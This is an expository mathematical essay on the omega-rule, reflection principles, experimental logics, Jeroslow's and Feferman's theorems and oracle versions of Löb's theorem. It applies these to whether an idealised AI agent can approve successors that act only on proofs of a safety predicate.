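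Each step of a search tree is easy to check, and every step is correct even when A is false. The tree fails to be a proof only if some branch never ends. Knowing that the conclusion is true doesn't help tell whether a proof is valid. The codes in Frittaion's proof of completeness for Pi^1_1 are all supposed proofs of "for all x, x = x", and no program can separate the valid ones from the rest.

An agent whose successor gives it such a program as a proof therefore needs a further reason to believe that the program always works. For the program about ZF, it needs a reason to believe that ZF is consistent. The agent can still accept some programs, such as those that come with an argument it can check. But if the agent runs on a computer and accepts no false sentences, it must fail to accept some true ones. Otherwise, a program could list TA by listing the sentences the agent accepts, and no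 program can list TA.

### Guessing a proof from examples

*On the Use of the Constructive Omega-Rule Within Automated Deduction* (Baker, Ireland and Smaill, 1991) uses a version of this rule to help a computer find ordinary proofs. It addresses a common difficulty with induction, where a prover often has to guess a more general statement before it can prove the original one.

Baker, in *Automated Deduction in Arithmetic with the Omega Rule*, illustrates the method with the equation (x + x) + x = x + (x + x). The prover has two axioms for addition, where s(x) is the next number after x:

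- 0 + y = y
- s(x) + y = s(x + y)

Direct induction fails at the step from x to s(x), where the prover has to simplify (s(x) + s(x)) + s(x). The second axiom moves an s outwards only from the left-hand term of a sum, so the other occurrences of s(x) stay as they are, and the result never matches the induction hypothesis.

Any particular case, such as x = 100, takes only calculation. The system proves several cases, compares the proofs, and guesses a general proof that has n as a parameter. It writes n as s applied n times to 0 and proceeds as follows:

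1. On the left, apply the second axiom n times to the inner sum n + n, then the first axiom once.
2. On the right, apply the second axiom n times to the outer sum, then the first axiom once.
3. On the left, apply the second axiom n times to the outer sum.
4. Both sides are now s applied n times to n + n.

A guess from finitely many examples may be wrong, so the system checks it by induction on n. For instance, it proves that for every n, applying the second axiom n times moves n copies of s out of the left-hand term. If every block of steps has such a proof, the general proof is correct for every n. Baker reports that guessing can take exponentially many steps, while checking takes only polynomially many. She showed that the implementation was sound and left open whether it was complete. *A proof environment for arithmetic with the Omega rule* (Baker, 1994) describes the resulting system,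 CORE, which makes and checks its guesses automatically.

The general proof also shows how to find an ordinary one. It never breaks up the second and third x on the left or the last two on the right, so the system can rename them all to y. PA proves the new equation, (x + y) + y = x + (y + y), by induction on x, and the original equation is the case where y is x. In this example the omega-rule made a proof easier to find but did not prove anything that PA cannot prove.

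### The formalised omega-rule

We can turn the demand for a check into a rule of its own. Let T be an r.e. theory that includes PA. The formalised omega-rule is:

if T proves "for every x, T proves A(x)", infer "for all x, A(x)".

This is the same as accepting a program as a proof when T proves that the program outputs a T-proof of A(x) for every x. If T proves this about a program, then T also proves that every A(x) has a T-proof, which is what the rule requires. Conversely, if T proves that every A(x) has a T-proof, then T proves that a program that searches for one always succeeds.

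A computer can check each use of this rule, because the premise is a single sentence with a finite proof. But the rule no longer gives all of TA. Assume again that ZF is consistent. For each n, PA proves that n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in ZF, but PA does not prove that it proves all of these sentences. If it did, ZF would prove this too, and since ZF proves that PA is sound, ZF would prove its own consistency, contradicting Gödel's second theorem. So the formalised rule applied to PA does not prove Con(ZF) in one step, although the full rule and the recursive rule both do.

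Feferman showed exactly how much the formalised rule adds.

**Theorem.** Adding to T every conclusion of the formalised omega-rule gives the same theory as adding uniform reflection for T.

To see that reflection is enough, suppose T proves "for every x, T proves A(x)". Uniform reflection gives "for every x, if T proves A(x), then A(x)", and together these imply "for every x, A(x)".

To derive reflection from the rule, take any formula A(x), and let C(p, x) be "if p codes a proof of A(x) in T, then A(x)". As in the derivation of reflection from the full rule, T proves C(p, x) for each particular p and x. That reasoning can be formalized in T for all pairs, so T has a finite proof of "for every p and x, T proves C(p, x)". The rule then gives "for every p and x, C(p, x)", which is uniform reflection for A.

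Applying the rule to PA gives S_1, which has computable axioms and so, by Löb's theorem, doesn't prove its own consistency. The rule must also refer to provability in the original theory T. If an r.e. theory U included PA and were closed under the rule "if U proves 'for every x, U proves A(x)', infer 'for all x, A(x)'", then by the argument above U would prove uniform reflection for itself, and so would be inconsistent.

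### Names for infinite stages

Repeating the step gives S_1, S_2, S_3 and so on, and then their union S_ω, to which we can add reflection again. Turing studied sequences of this kind in 1939 under the name "ordinal logics". To list the axioms of a stage, a program needs a finite description of how far the sequence has gone. Stephen Kleene's system of ordinal notations provides one by using numbers as names for ordinals:

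- The number 1 names 0.
- If a names an ordinal, then 2^a names the next one.
- If a program e outputs names e(0), e(1), e(2) and so on, each of which we can reach by building up from the one before, then 3 × 5^e names the limit of the ordinals they name. Here e is the code number of the program.

So 1, 2, 4 and 16 name 0, 1, 2 and 3. A program that outputs 1, 2, 4, 16 and so on gives a name for ω. Infinitely many programs have these outputs, so ω has infinitely many names.

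We now attach a theory PA_a to each name a. PA_1 is PA. The theory for 2^a is PA_a plus reflection for PA_a. The theory for 3 × 5^e is the union of the theories for e(0), e(1), e(2) and so on. A program can list the axioms of PA_a for any number a, whether or not a is a valid name. If a is valid, PA_a is sound, because reflection for a sound theory is true.

### How a name can contain the answer

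Turing proved that for any true Pi_1 sentence "for all x, B(x)", there is a name for ω + 1 whose theory proves the sentence. His sequences used local reflection, but here we need only that each stage proves the consistency of the stage before. The construction uses a program e that can refer to its own code, just as the diagonal lemma allows a sentence to refer to itself. Let d be 3 × 5^e. Given n, the program checks B(0) through B(n). It outputs the usual name for n if they all hold, and 2^d if one fails.

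1. Suppose that B(k) is false for some k. Then e(k) is 2^d, so PA_d includes the theory for 2^d, which proves that PA_d is consistent. PA_d therefore proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent.
2. PA can carry out the reasoning in step 1. So PA proves that if PA_d is consistent, then B(x) holds for every x.
3. The theory for 2^d includes PA and proves that PA_d is consistent. So it proves "for all x, B(x)".

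If the sentence is true, e outputs only the usual names, d names ω, and 2^d names ω + 1. If the sentence is false, d is not a valid name, because the ordinal it names would have to be larger than itself. So to know that d is valid, we must already know that B never fails.

If ZF is consistent, we can take B(x) to be "x does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in ZF". The theory for 2^d then proves Con(ZF) after only ω + 1 rounds of reflection starting from PA. If we use the ordinary name for ω + 1 instead, the theory does not prove Con(ZF), because ZF proves that this theory is sound. Both theories use ω + 1 rounds of reflection and differ only in the program that describes the first ω stages.

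Turing conjectured that sequences of this kind would prove every true sentence of arithmetic. Feferman refuted this for local reflection, and the theory T_1 (PA with all true Pi_1 sentences) shows why. T_1 proves local reflection for PA and, by the same argument, for any r.e. theory whose theorems it includes. So T_1 includes the theorems of every stage with a valid name, however long the sequence. There is a true Pi_2 sentence that T_1 does not prove, so no such stage proves it either.

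### Why uniform reflection reaches every truth

Feferman proved in 1962 that with uniform reflection the stages do reach every true sentence. His proof uses increasingly complicated versions of Turing's trick. A shorter proof in *Feferman's completeness theorem* combines Schütte's search tree with the formalised omega-rule.

For any sentence A, the nodes of its search tree can be arranged in a single line so that each node comes after all the nodes above it and the root comes last. This line is a well-order exactly when every branch of the tree ends, and so exactly when A is true. For each node σ, let PA_σ be PA plus uniform reflection for PA_τ, for every node τ earlier than σ in the line. Let PA_σ⁺ be PA_σ plus uniform reflection for PA_σ. The claim is that for every node σ, PA_σ⁺ proves that the list at σ is true.

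The main case is a node σ where we break down "for all x, B(x)". The nodes directly above it are σ_0, σ_1, σ_2 and so on, and the list at σ_n has B(n) in place of the general sentence. Assume that PA proves the claim for all these nodes. They come earlier in the line than σ, so PA_σ includes every PA_{σ_n}⁺. PA therefore proves "for every n, PA_σ proves the list at σ_n". PA_σ⁺ includes the formalised omega-rule, so it proves the list at σ from this sentence.

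The proof assumes that PA proves the claim for earlier nodes, instead of assuming that the claim is true of them. Löb's theorem makes this sufficient. Let θ(x) be any formula, and suppose that PA proves "for every x, if PA proves that θ holds of everything before x, then θ(x)". We can reason in PA as follows. If PA proves that θ holds of everything, then for each x it proves that θ holds of everything before x, so θ(x) holds. So PA proves "if PA proves 'for all x, θ(x)', then for all x, θ(x)". By Löb's theorem, PA proves "for all x, θ(x)".

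This kind of induction does not require the line to be a well-order, so the claim also holds for the search tree of a false sentence. For example, the tree for "every number is even" has a branch that never ends, so the line has an infinite descending sequence of nodes. PA still proves that the theory at the root, with reflection added, proves "every number is even". That theory is unsound, since each theory in the sequence relies on the soundness of theories earlier in the line, and the sequence never ends.

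So for every sentence A, true or false, we can write a program for a theory that starts from PA, repeats reflection along a line, and proves A. We should trust that theory only if the line is a well-order, which it is exactly when A is true. The construction therefore gives us no evidence for A. *Feferman's completeness theorem* includes a passage in which Franzen called the theorem "a dramatic illustration of the role of intensionality in logic", meaning that results can depend on how we describe a theory as well as on what it contains.

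No program can list only valid names and include, for every true sentence, a name whose theory proves it. Otherwise we could list all the theorems of these theories by program, and this would be a list of TA, which no program can produce.

### How many repetitions it takes

Feferman's bound on the number of repetitions was much larger than necessary. The search-tree proof gives a bound of ω^(ω²), and Frittaion credits Jens Erik Fenstad with reducing Feferman's bound to ω^ω.

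*Feferman's completeness theorem* proves a sharper result for well-orders that a computer can describe. Every true Pi_{2n+1} sentence follows from uniform reflection along some such well-order of type ω^n + 1. This is the best possible bound, because for each n ≥ 1 some true Pi_{2n} sentence doesn't follow along any such well-order of type ω^n or less. For example, ω + 1 is enough for every true Pi_3 sentence, but some true Pi_2 sentence doesn't follow along any of these well-orders of type ω or less. If we use Kleene's names instead, ω^(n+1) + 1 is enough for every true Pi_{2n+1} sentence, which gives Turing's ω + 1 when n = 0.

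These small bounds show that the number of repetitions is a poor measure of a theory's strength, because for any given truth, some well-chosen short sequence proves it. The number is informative only if we restrict ourselves to natural ways of describing ordinals, and then short sequences no longer prove statements such as Con(ZF).

### An agent that climbs

An agent that uses PA_a, for some valid name a, can approve a successor that uses any earlier stage on the way to PA_a, for any goal expressible by a formula of arithmetic. It cannot approve a successor that uses PA_a itself. As with the earlier chains, only finitely many approvals can follow.

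The agent could also try to move up to stronger theories. If it trusts PA_a, it has good reason to trust the theory for 2^a, which adds only the claim that PA_a is sound. A limit stage is harder to trust, because the agent must know that a program always outputs valid names. With Turing's names, knowing this amounts to knowing the sentence the agent hoped to prove.

A cautious agent might adopt a new stage only after its current theory proves that the stage's name is valid. Stating this takes second-order arithmetic, so suppose that every stage is a theory in that language. Let U be the set of all sentences the agent can ever prove by climbing this way. U is r.e., because we can list it by running the agent. If the agent adopts only true axioms, U is sound, and by Gödel's second theorem U does not prove its own consistency. The agent's theory at any moment is part of U, so it does not prove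 U's consistency either. The agent therefore cannot prove that everything it will later accept is true, and it cannot approve a successor that climbs by the same procedure.

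## Can a theory that revises its theorems certify its own consistency?

The climbing agent cannot certify its own consistency because it only adds sentences to its theory, so a program can list everything it will accept. A program that may withdraw sentences can settle on a set that no program can list, and some theories of this kind prove their own consistency.

### Programs that may change their answers

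Suppose we want to know whether a program p halts. We can answer "no" at once, run p, and change the answer to "yes" if p stops. The last answer is always correct, but while it is "no" we cannot tell whether it will change. A set is limit-computable if some program answers "is x in the set?" in this way for every x, changing its answer only finitely often for each x.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam and the computer scientist E. Mark Gold introduced this idea in papers in the same 1965 issue of the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*. In *contradiction-free vs consistent*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, Raatikainen (1999) describes Putnam's version as a Turing machine that prints a finite series of yeses and nos, the last of which is correct. He considers such procedures constructive and notes that they can generate a model of any consistent theory with computable axioms.

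Shoenfield's limit lemma identifies the limit-computable sets with the Delta_2 sets, for which both "x is in the set" and "x is not in the set" have Sigma_2 definitions. One direction is immediate, because "from some step on, the answer is always yes" is Sigma_2, and so is the same statement with "no". For the other direction, suppose that

- x is in the set exactly when there is an a such that R(x, a, b) holds for every b, and
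- x is not in the set exactly when there is an a such that S(x, a, b) holds for every b,

where a computer can check R and S. At step t, the program finds the smallest a that passes the R test or the S test for every b up to t. It answers "yes" if a passes the R test and "no" otherwise. Every a that fails a test does so at some step, so the program eventually settles on the smallest a that never fails, and this gives the correct answer.

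### Experimental logics

Robert Jeroslow (1975), in *Experimental logics and Δ⁰₂-theories*, applied the idea to theories. An experimental logic is a computable relation H(t, x, y), which we read as "at time t, we accept y as a justification of the sentence x". Godziszewski, in *Experimental Logic as a Model of Developement of Mathematical Knowledge*, sets out Jeroslow's definitions:

- A sentence is *recurring* if, after every time t, there is a later time at which the logic accepts some justification of it.
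- A sentence is *stable* if the logic accepts one fixed justification of it at every time from some point on.
- The logic is *convergent* if every recurring sentence is stable.

The theorems of the logic are its recurring sentences. An ordinary r.e. theory is the special case in which the justifications are proofs and are never withdrawn.

Petr Hájek (1977), in *Experimental logics and Π⁰₃ theories*, presents experimental logics as models of human reasoning by trial and error, in which mechanical events add and remove axioms. He reports that the sets of recurring sentences are exactly the Pi_2 sets, the sets of stable sentences exactly the Sigma_2 sets, and the sets of theorems of convergent logics exactly the Delta_2 sets.

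A sentence can recur without being stable. Suppose a program accepts each Pi_1 sentence until it finds a counterexample, along with everything it has so far proved from PA and the Pi_1 sentences it still accepts. It withdraws each false Pi_1 sentence once and keeps the true ones forever. But it may prove a sentence A from a false Pi_1 sentence, withdraw A when it refutes that sentence, prove A again from another false Pi_1 sentence, and so on forever. The stable sentences of this logic are exactly the theorems of T_1, the theory consisting of PA and all true Pi_1 sentences, but the logic does not converge.

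### Feferman's description of PA

Feferman had already used a similar idea in 1960 to describe PA itself. In his description, x is an axiom if

x is an axiom of PA, and the axioms of PA with codes up to x do not together prove 0 = 1.

A program could accept the axioms of PA in order and withdraw the later ones if it finds a contradiction. Since PA is consistent, the program never withdraws anything, so "the axioms the program keeps" describes exactly the axioms of PA.

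PA proves that the theory with this description is consistent. Suppose that some axioms satisfying the description led to a contradiction. The proof of that contradiction would use finitely many axioms, so one of them would have the largest code, x. But x satisfies the description, so the axioms with codes up to x, which include all the axioms in the proof, are consistent.

Let □A now mean that A is provable from the axioms that satisfy Feferman's description. D2 holds as usual. D1 holds because PA proves the consistency of each finite set of its axioms, and so proves of each particular axiom that it satisfies the description. By Löb's theorem, D3 must fail.

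The usual proof of D3 fails in a case that PA cannot rule out. If PA were inconsistent, the description would fit only finitely many axioms, those before the first contradiction. These axioms would form a consistent theory, so by Gödel's second theorem they would not prove their own consistency. But they would have to prove it in order to prove that the last of them fits the description.

Feferman's result shows that a sound theory can prove its own consistency if we describe its axioms in an unusual way. This gives a doubter no reason to trust PA, because the description leaves out anything that would cause a contradiction. The description is Pi_1 and therefore also Sigma_2, so by Chao and Seraji's generalised second theorem, PA does not prove that the theory with this description is Sigma_1-sound.

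### A theory that proves itself consistent

Feferman changed the description of PA but not its theorems. Jeroslow instead constructed a consistent Delta_2 extension of PA that proves its own consistency in the standard formulation. Chao and Seraji generalise his example to higher levels of complexity.

List all the sentences of arithmetic as χ_0, χ_1, χ_2 and so on, with χ_0 = Con(PA). Start with PA and go through the list in order. If χ_i is consistent with PA and the sentences added so far, add χ_i. Otherwise add ¬χ_i. Let J be PA together with all the added sentences.

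Each step preserves consistency. If χ_i is inconsistent with the theory built so far, that theory already proves ¬χ_i, so adding ¬χ_i adds no new theorems. J is consistent because any proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many of the added sentences. It is also complete, because every sentence or its negation is added at some step.

A program that can revise its choices can build J in the limit, but no program can build it in one pass, because no program can decide whether χ_i is consistent with the earlier sentences. The revising program accepts each χ_i until it finds a contradiction, then replaces χ_i with ¬χ_i and reconsiders every later sentence from scratch. If ¬χ_i also leads to a contradiction, the earlier sentences are inconsistent, and the program will eventually find a contradiction among them and revise one.

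The program settles on each sentence after a bounded number of revisions. Its current choices form a string of binary digits, with 0 where it accepts a sentence and 1 where it accepts the negation. The binary number formed by the first k digits can only increase, so these digits change at most 2^k − 1 times.

San Mauro's *Trial and error mathematics* describes a related approach that Roberto Magari developed in the 1970s. Magari's "dialectical systems" have a function that proposes statements, an operator that derives consequences, and a code for contradiction. If a system uses classical logic and its operator derives no contradiction from the empty set of premises, it builds a completion of some theory in the limit. San Mauro and his collaborators found that the accepted statements always form a Delta_2 set, and that a program can compute in advance a bound on how often such a system changes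 its answer on each statement. They also studied two variants with a further mechanism for revision, one of which yields a completion of PA that neither the original systems nor the other variant can produce.

To show that J proves its own consistency, we need a formula for its axioms. Call a finite sequence of sentences a correct record if, for each i, its ith entry is χ_i when χ_i is consistent with PA and the earlier entries, and ¬χ_i otherwise. A sentence is an axiom of J if it is an axiom of PA or the last entry of a correct record. This definition is Sigma_2 and follows the construction of J.

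1. PA is sound, so Con(PA) is true and therefore consistent with PA. The construction adds it at the start, and J contains Con(PA).
2. PA proves that if PA is consistent, there is exactly one correct record of each length, and its entries are consistent with PA. The proof is by induction on the length, using the argument that each step preserves consistency.
3. PA therefore proves that if PA is consistent, so is J. A contradiction in J would use finitely many added sentences, all of which appear in a single correct record.
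4. Since J contains both PA and Con(PA), J proves Con(J).

The result depends on which sentence comes first. If we begin the list with "PA is inconsistent" instead, the construction accepts it, because by Gödel's second theorem this sentence is consistent with PA. The resulting theory includes PA and proves that it does, so it proves its own inconsistency, even though it is consistent, as J is. J proves the right answer only because we put that answer first and PA does not refute it.

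### False theorems about its own theorems

The second sentence on the list can already make J prove something false about itself. Let χ_1 be "PA + Con(PA) is inconsistent". χ_1 is false, but by Gödel's second theorem PA + Con(PA) does not refute it, so the construction accepts it. J now proves that Con(PA) is inconsistent with PA and hence, by the definition of J, that the construction rejected Con(PA) and added its negation. So J proves both Con(PA) and "Con(PA) is not a theorem of J". D1 therefore fails, because J proves Con(PA) but not □Con(PA), where □ now means provability in J.

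A better choice of χ_1 would avoid this mistake, but D1 fails whatever the order of the list. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence N that amounts to "I am not a theorem of J", so that PA proves N ↔ ¬□N. J is complete, so it proves either N or ¬N.

- If J proves N, it also proves ¬□N, which is false. D1 fails for N, because a consistent theory that proves ¬□N does not prove □N.
- If J proves ¬N, it also proves □N, which is false because J is consistent and so does not prove N. Since J proves both □N and its own consistency, it also proves ¬□¬N. D1 fails for ¬N.

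In both cases, J proves a sentence and also proves that this sentence is not one of its theorems.

### Jeroslow's theorem

J also proves some false sentence of the form "program p halts". This follows from a general limit on theories that settle every question about their own theorems.

**Theorem (Jeroslow).** Every consistent limit-computable theory that includes PA omits some true Pi_1 sentence.

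Godziszewski proves this using a sentence that denies its own recurrence, and the following proof uses the same idea. Let T be such a theory, and let q be a program that answers "is x a theorem of T?" in the limit. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence M that PA proves equivalent to "from some step on, q always answers 'no' about M". Suppose T contains every true Pi_1 sentence.

- Suppose M is not a theorem of T. Then there is a step t from which q always answers "no" about M. "From step t on, q always answers 'no' about M" is a true Pi_1 sentence, so T proves it. But this sentence implies M, so T proves M after all.
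- Suppose M is a theorem of T. Then there is a step t from which q always answers "yes" about M, and T proves this true Pi_1 sentence. T also proves M, which says that q eventually always answers "no". The two claims contradict each other, so T is inconsistent.

Both cases are impossible, so T omits a true Pi_1 sentence. In particular, no convergent experimental logic has exactly the theorems of T_1.

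When T is J, the proof also yields a false theorem. J is complete, so it proves the negation of every true Pi_1 sentence it omits. J therefore proves that q will change its answer about M again after what is in fact its last change. For each later step, J also proves that q does not change its answer at that step. So J is omega-inconsistent as well as Sigma_1-unsound.

This reasoning uses only the facts that J is consistent and complete, that it includes PA, and that the program settles on every sentence. PA + Con(PA) proves all of these, and J includes PA + Con(PA), so J proves that it has a false Sigma_1 theorem. J therefore proves that it is consistent but unsound.

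### An agent that uses J

J proves that its own Pi_1 theorems are true. If a Pi_1 sentence is false, PA refutes it by a finite computation, so a consistent theory that includes PA has no false Pi_1 theorems. This argument works inside J because J proves its own consistency. For every Pi_1 formula A(x), J therefore proves "for every x, if J proves A(x), then A(x)". No consistent r.e. theory that includes PA proves this about itself. Löb's theorem does not rule out J's proof, because D1 fails for J. Montague's theorem does not rule it out either, because it needs reflection for N, which is Pi_2 rather than Pi_1.

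If Safe(b) is a Pi_1 formula, an agent using J can therefore approve a successor that acts only on proofs of Safe(b) in J. That successor can approve another of the same kind, and this can continue indefinitely because no agent has to use a weaker theory than its maker.

However, no computer can be such a successor, because it cannot determine when a sentence has settled. Acting on the sentences that the program for J currently accepts would be unsafe, because the program accepts any sentence, including "action b never causes a disaster", until it finds that the sentence contradicts those before it on the list. In many cases it would find that contradiction only by computing as far as the disaster.

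Since J is limit-computable, a program with an oracle for the halting problem can decide which sentences belong to J. But the successor's behaviour then depends on the oracle's answers, so the claim that this behaviour never causes a disaster may no longer be Pi_1. The endless chain of approvals is therefore available only for goals that remain Pi_1 even when they account for the successor's later choices.

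J is also unsuitable for Sigma_1 goals such as "the task eventually gets finished". J proves some false sentences of this form, so an agent that relies on J may have a proof that someone will eventually press a button, even though nobody ever does. The procrastination paradox has the same outcome, but here the theory is consistent.

### Limits for better-behaved theories

Hájek extended Jeroslow's theorem to higher levels in 1977. Salehi and Seraji state his results using n-consistency, a graded version of omega-consistency. A theory is n-consistent if it never proves "there is an x such that B(x)", for a Pi_{n−1} formula B, while also refuting B(0), B(1), B(2) and so on. For n = 1 this is the same as Sigma_1-soundness, so J is not even 1-consistent. Hájek's results concern theories that include PA:

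- If a consistent theory has a Delta_n set of theorems, it omits some true Pi_{n−1} sentence. Jeroslow's theorem is the case n = 2.
- If an n-consistent theory has a Pi_n set of theorems, where n ≥ 2, it omits some true Pi_{n−1} sentence and leaves some Pi_n sentence undecided.
- If a consistent theory has a Pi_1 set of axioms and contains all true Pi_1 sentences, it leaves some Pi_2 sentence undecided.

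Salehi and Seraji repair a small gap in Hájek's proof of the result about Pi_n sets of theorems and strengthen the result by finding an undecided sentence that is only Pi_{n−1}. They also extend the result about Pi_1 sets of axioms to every level.

Salehi and Seraji prove that a consistent theory can be complete even if its axioms form a Pi_1 set, so the extra condition of n-consistency is needed. Rosser had shown that every consistent r.e. theory that includes PA is incomplete, and two later papers claimed to extend this to theories that are not r.e. Salehi and Seraji find mistakes in one and cite a refutation of the other.

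We can turn J into such a theory with a trick due to William Craig, which Chao and Seraji adapt. The definition of J has the form "A is an axiom if there is a k such that A and k pass a certain Pi_1 test". For every pair that passes, we instead take the sentence "A and k = k" as an axiom. These axioms have the same consequences as the original ones. A program can now start with all sentences of this form and delete those whose pair fails the test. It never has to restore an axiom, though which sentences follow from the remaining axioms may still change many times.

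Jeroslow also showed, in Chao and Seraji's rewording, that a Delta_2 extension of PA cannot prove its own Sigma_2-soundness if it is Sigma_1-sound and meets some further technical conditions. The generalised second theorem drops the technical conditions and shows that such a theory cannot prove even its own Sigma_1-soundness. So if a program may withdraw its conclusions but never settles on a false claim that some program halts, its settled conclusions do not include the statement that it never does so.

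### Savelyev's theorem

Savelyev's *Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* (2022) announced incompleteness theorems for stably computably enumerable systems. A program for such a system may print a sentence and later withdraw it, and the sentence is a theorem if the program eventually keeps it for good. Savelyev's standard example of a stably computably enumerable set is the set of polynomial equations with no integer solutions, because a program can accept every equation and withdraw any for which it finds a solution. The stably computably enumerable sets are the Sigma_2 sets, which Hájek had characterised as the sets of stable sentences.

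According to the abstract, a 1-consistent system of this kind that proves the axioms of PA does not prove a certain true sentence of arithmetic. If the system is also 2-consistent, it does not refute that sentence either. The result is claimed to be the first extension of Gödel's second theorem beyond systems whose theorems a computer can list.

The claim of priority is wrong. Jeroslow's 1975 result on Sigma_2-soundness already covered some theories that are not r.e. Chao and Seraji's theorem appeared six years before Savelyev's preprint and covers every 1-consistent, Sigma_2-definable theory that includes PA.

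Savelyev withdrew the preprint on 17 December 2024, noting that its framework had gaps. Its replacement, *Incompleteness Theorems via Turing Category* (Savelyev 2024), no longer claims priority in its abstract or introduction, but offers a different method of proof. It avoids the derivability conditions and the diagonal lemma, and uses a diagonal argument from category theory that Savelyev compares to Cantor's original one. He emphasises that the construction gives the Gödel sentence explicitly even for Sigma_2 theories. Explicit constructions already existed, since Salehi and Seraji's incompleteness proof for Sigma_n-sound theories is constructive. They also prove that no constructive proof is possible from n-consistency when n > 2.

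### Human minds and revisable machines

The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose have argued that Gödel's theorems show that the human mind is not a machine. In one version, a mathematician can see that her own reasoning is consistent, whereas no consistent machine can prove this about itself. But people change their minds, so even if a mechanical process produces everything a mathematician asserts, there may be no program that lists the sentences she eventually settles on. In that case, Gödel's theorem in its usual form does not apply to those sentences. J, for example, is a mechanical process whose settled theorems include its own consistency.

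Martin Kaså's *Experimental logics, mechanism and knowable consistency* (2012) discusses Allen Hazen's suggestion that experimental logics could represent the human mathematical mind. Kaså finds some merit in the model and is not persuaded by Lucas and Penrose, but he doubts that experimental logics have much bearing on whether we can know our own consistency. The details of J support this doubt. J contains Con(PA) because of where that sentence falls on a list, not because of any evidence for it, and a mathematician whose reasoning followed J would also have a proof that some of her settled views are false.

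Savelyev draws a different conclusion. His 2020 preprint, *Incompleteness for stably consistent formal systems*, proposed "stable consistency" to describe the sense in which human beings are consistent. His 2022 preprint considers the sentences of arithmetic that humanity would settle on if it did mathematics forever. If the physical processes behind this are computable, the set of these sentences is stably computably enumerable, though it may not be computably enumerable.

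Savelyev uses this to revise Gödel's disjunction, the claim that either the mind surpasses every machine or there are mathematical problems it can never solve. He argues that the classical disjunction doesn't apply to a set that may not be r.e. In his version, if humanity's settled views include PA, then they must either not be stably computably enumerable, not be 1-consistent, or omit a certain true sentence of arithmetic. The preprint's framework had gaps, but Chao and Seraji's theorem supports a version of this claim in which the omitted sentence states the 1-consistency of those views. It is harder to justify treating humanity's views after infinite time as a single definite theory.

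Godziszewski goes further and identifies what mathematicians can know with what is limit-computable. The Pi_1 sentences that PA leaves undecided are all true, because PA refutes every false Pi_1 sentence. Adding them all to PA therefore gives T_1, which is not limit-computable by Jeroslow's theorem. Godziszewski concludes that undecidable sentences are not learnable, and that this explains why people find them so hard.

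The theorem supports less than this. A program can learn in the limit exactly which Pi_1 sentences PA leaves undecided, by assuming that each such sentence is undecided until it finds a proof or refutation in PA. But no program can learn in the limit the set of all consequences of PA and those undecided sentences together. Adding any one of them to PA, such as Con(PA), still gives an r.e. theory. The theorem therefore does not explain why any particular undecided sentence is hard to know.

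## Can an agent with an oracle trust a copy of itself?

The program that builds J gives no signal when an answer is final, so an agent cannot safely act on its answers. An oracle would remove this difficulty, because a program can consult it at any step and get correct answers to a fixed class of questions. The agent would still have to decide which successors to approve, and some of them may have the same oracle.

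### Programs that ask questions

Turing's *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1938, published 1939) introduced the idea of an oracle and also contains his ordinal logics. Turing added a special state to his machines. When a machine enters this state, the oracle answers a question marked on the tape, and the machine moves to one of two other states depending on whether the answer is yes or no. Turing said nothing about the nature of the oracle except that "it cannot be a machine".

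For a set A, a program with oracle A is an ordinary program with one extra instruction, "is n in A?". The halting oracle, H_1, decides whether each ordinary program halts, but not whether programs that use H_1 halt. The halting problem for programs with oracle A is called the jump of A and is always harder than A.

No program with an oracle A can correctly decide, for every program with oracle A, whether it halts. *The consistent guessing problem is easier than the halting problem* gives a short proof for the halting oracle, and the same proof works for any A. Suppose a program M with oracle A could do this. Let D be the program with oracle A that runs M on D itself, halts if M outputs "no", and runs forever if M outputs "yes". Then M is wrong about whether D halts, which contradicts the assumption.

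Let H_2 be the jump of H_1, H_3 the jump of H_2, and so on. Post's theorem, which Leike and Hutter (2015) state in *On the Computability of AIXI*, links these oracles to quantifier counts. For example, a program with H_1 can confirm any true Sigma_2 sentence "there is an x such that R(x, y) holds for every y", where a computer can check R. For x = 0, 1, 2 and so on, it asks H_1 whether a search for a y that fails R would halt, until the answer is no. Conversely, "program p with oracle H_1 halts" is a Sigma_2 sentence, because it means that p has a finite halting run in which every oracle answer is correct, and each "no" answer is a Pi_1 claim. In general, H_n settles every Sigma_n and Pi_n sentence. Turing's oracle answered Pi_2 questions, so it was as powerful as H_2.

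### Löb's theorem with an oracle

We add to the language of arithmetic a symbol A(x), meant to hold of exactly the members of A. *Münchhausen provability* (Joosten, 2019) explains how to classify the sentences of this language by counting quantifiers as before and treating A(x) like an equation. A sentence is then Sigma_1 in A if it consists of "there is an x" followed by a condition that a program with oracle A can check.

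Let T be a theory in this language that satisfies three conditions. It includes PA, with induction for the new formulas. For each number n, it has whichever of "A(n)" and "not A(n)" is true as an axiom. Finally, a program with oracle A can list its axioms. The derivability conditions then hold:

- D1: if T proves S, some finite run of a program with oracle A finds the proof. The run consults A finitely often, and every answer is an axiom of T, so T can retrace the run and prove □S.
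- D2: we can still join two proofs into one.
- D3: T can carry out the argument for D1 itself, provided that the description of its axioms makes clear that the oracle's answers are among them.

Löb's ten-line proof uses nothing else, so T proves "if T proves S, then S" only when it proves S. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026) takes a similar approach in its computer-checked proof of the ordinary theorem, first proving an abstract version of Löb's theorem and then applying it to theories whose axioms a program can recognise.

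J is not a counterexample, because it does not contain all the answers of H_1. A program with H_1 can list J's axioms, and J proves its own consistency, but J also proves that some program halts when that program actually runs forever. If an agent with H_1 reasoned in J, its theory would contradict its oracle.

We can also continue the levels beyond the finite jumps. Joosten lets a proof at one level use a single true sentence from an oracle, and that sentence must state consistency at some lower level. At the bottom level this restriction does not weaken the oracle, because by a theorem of Friedman, Goldfarb and Harrington every Pi_1 sentence is equivalent to a consistency statement about any given consistent r.e. theory. The same construction works for levels indexed by infinite ordinals, as long as the theory can formalise the recursion that defines the levels. Löb's theorem holds at every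 level, and each level proves the consistency of all the lower ones but not its own.

### One question about a weaker successor

Suppose that for each action b there is an ordinary program p_b that simulates everything that happens after b, including what the successor does, and prints "bad" if a disaster occurs. Safe(b) is the Pi_1 sentence "p_b never prints 'bad'". The successor runs on an ordinary computer and performs b only after it has found a proof of Safe(b) in PA. To approve it, the agent needs the principle

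for every b, if PA proves Safe(b), then Safe(b).

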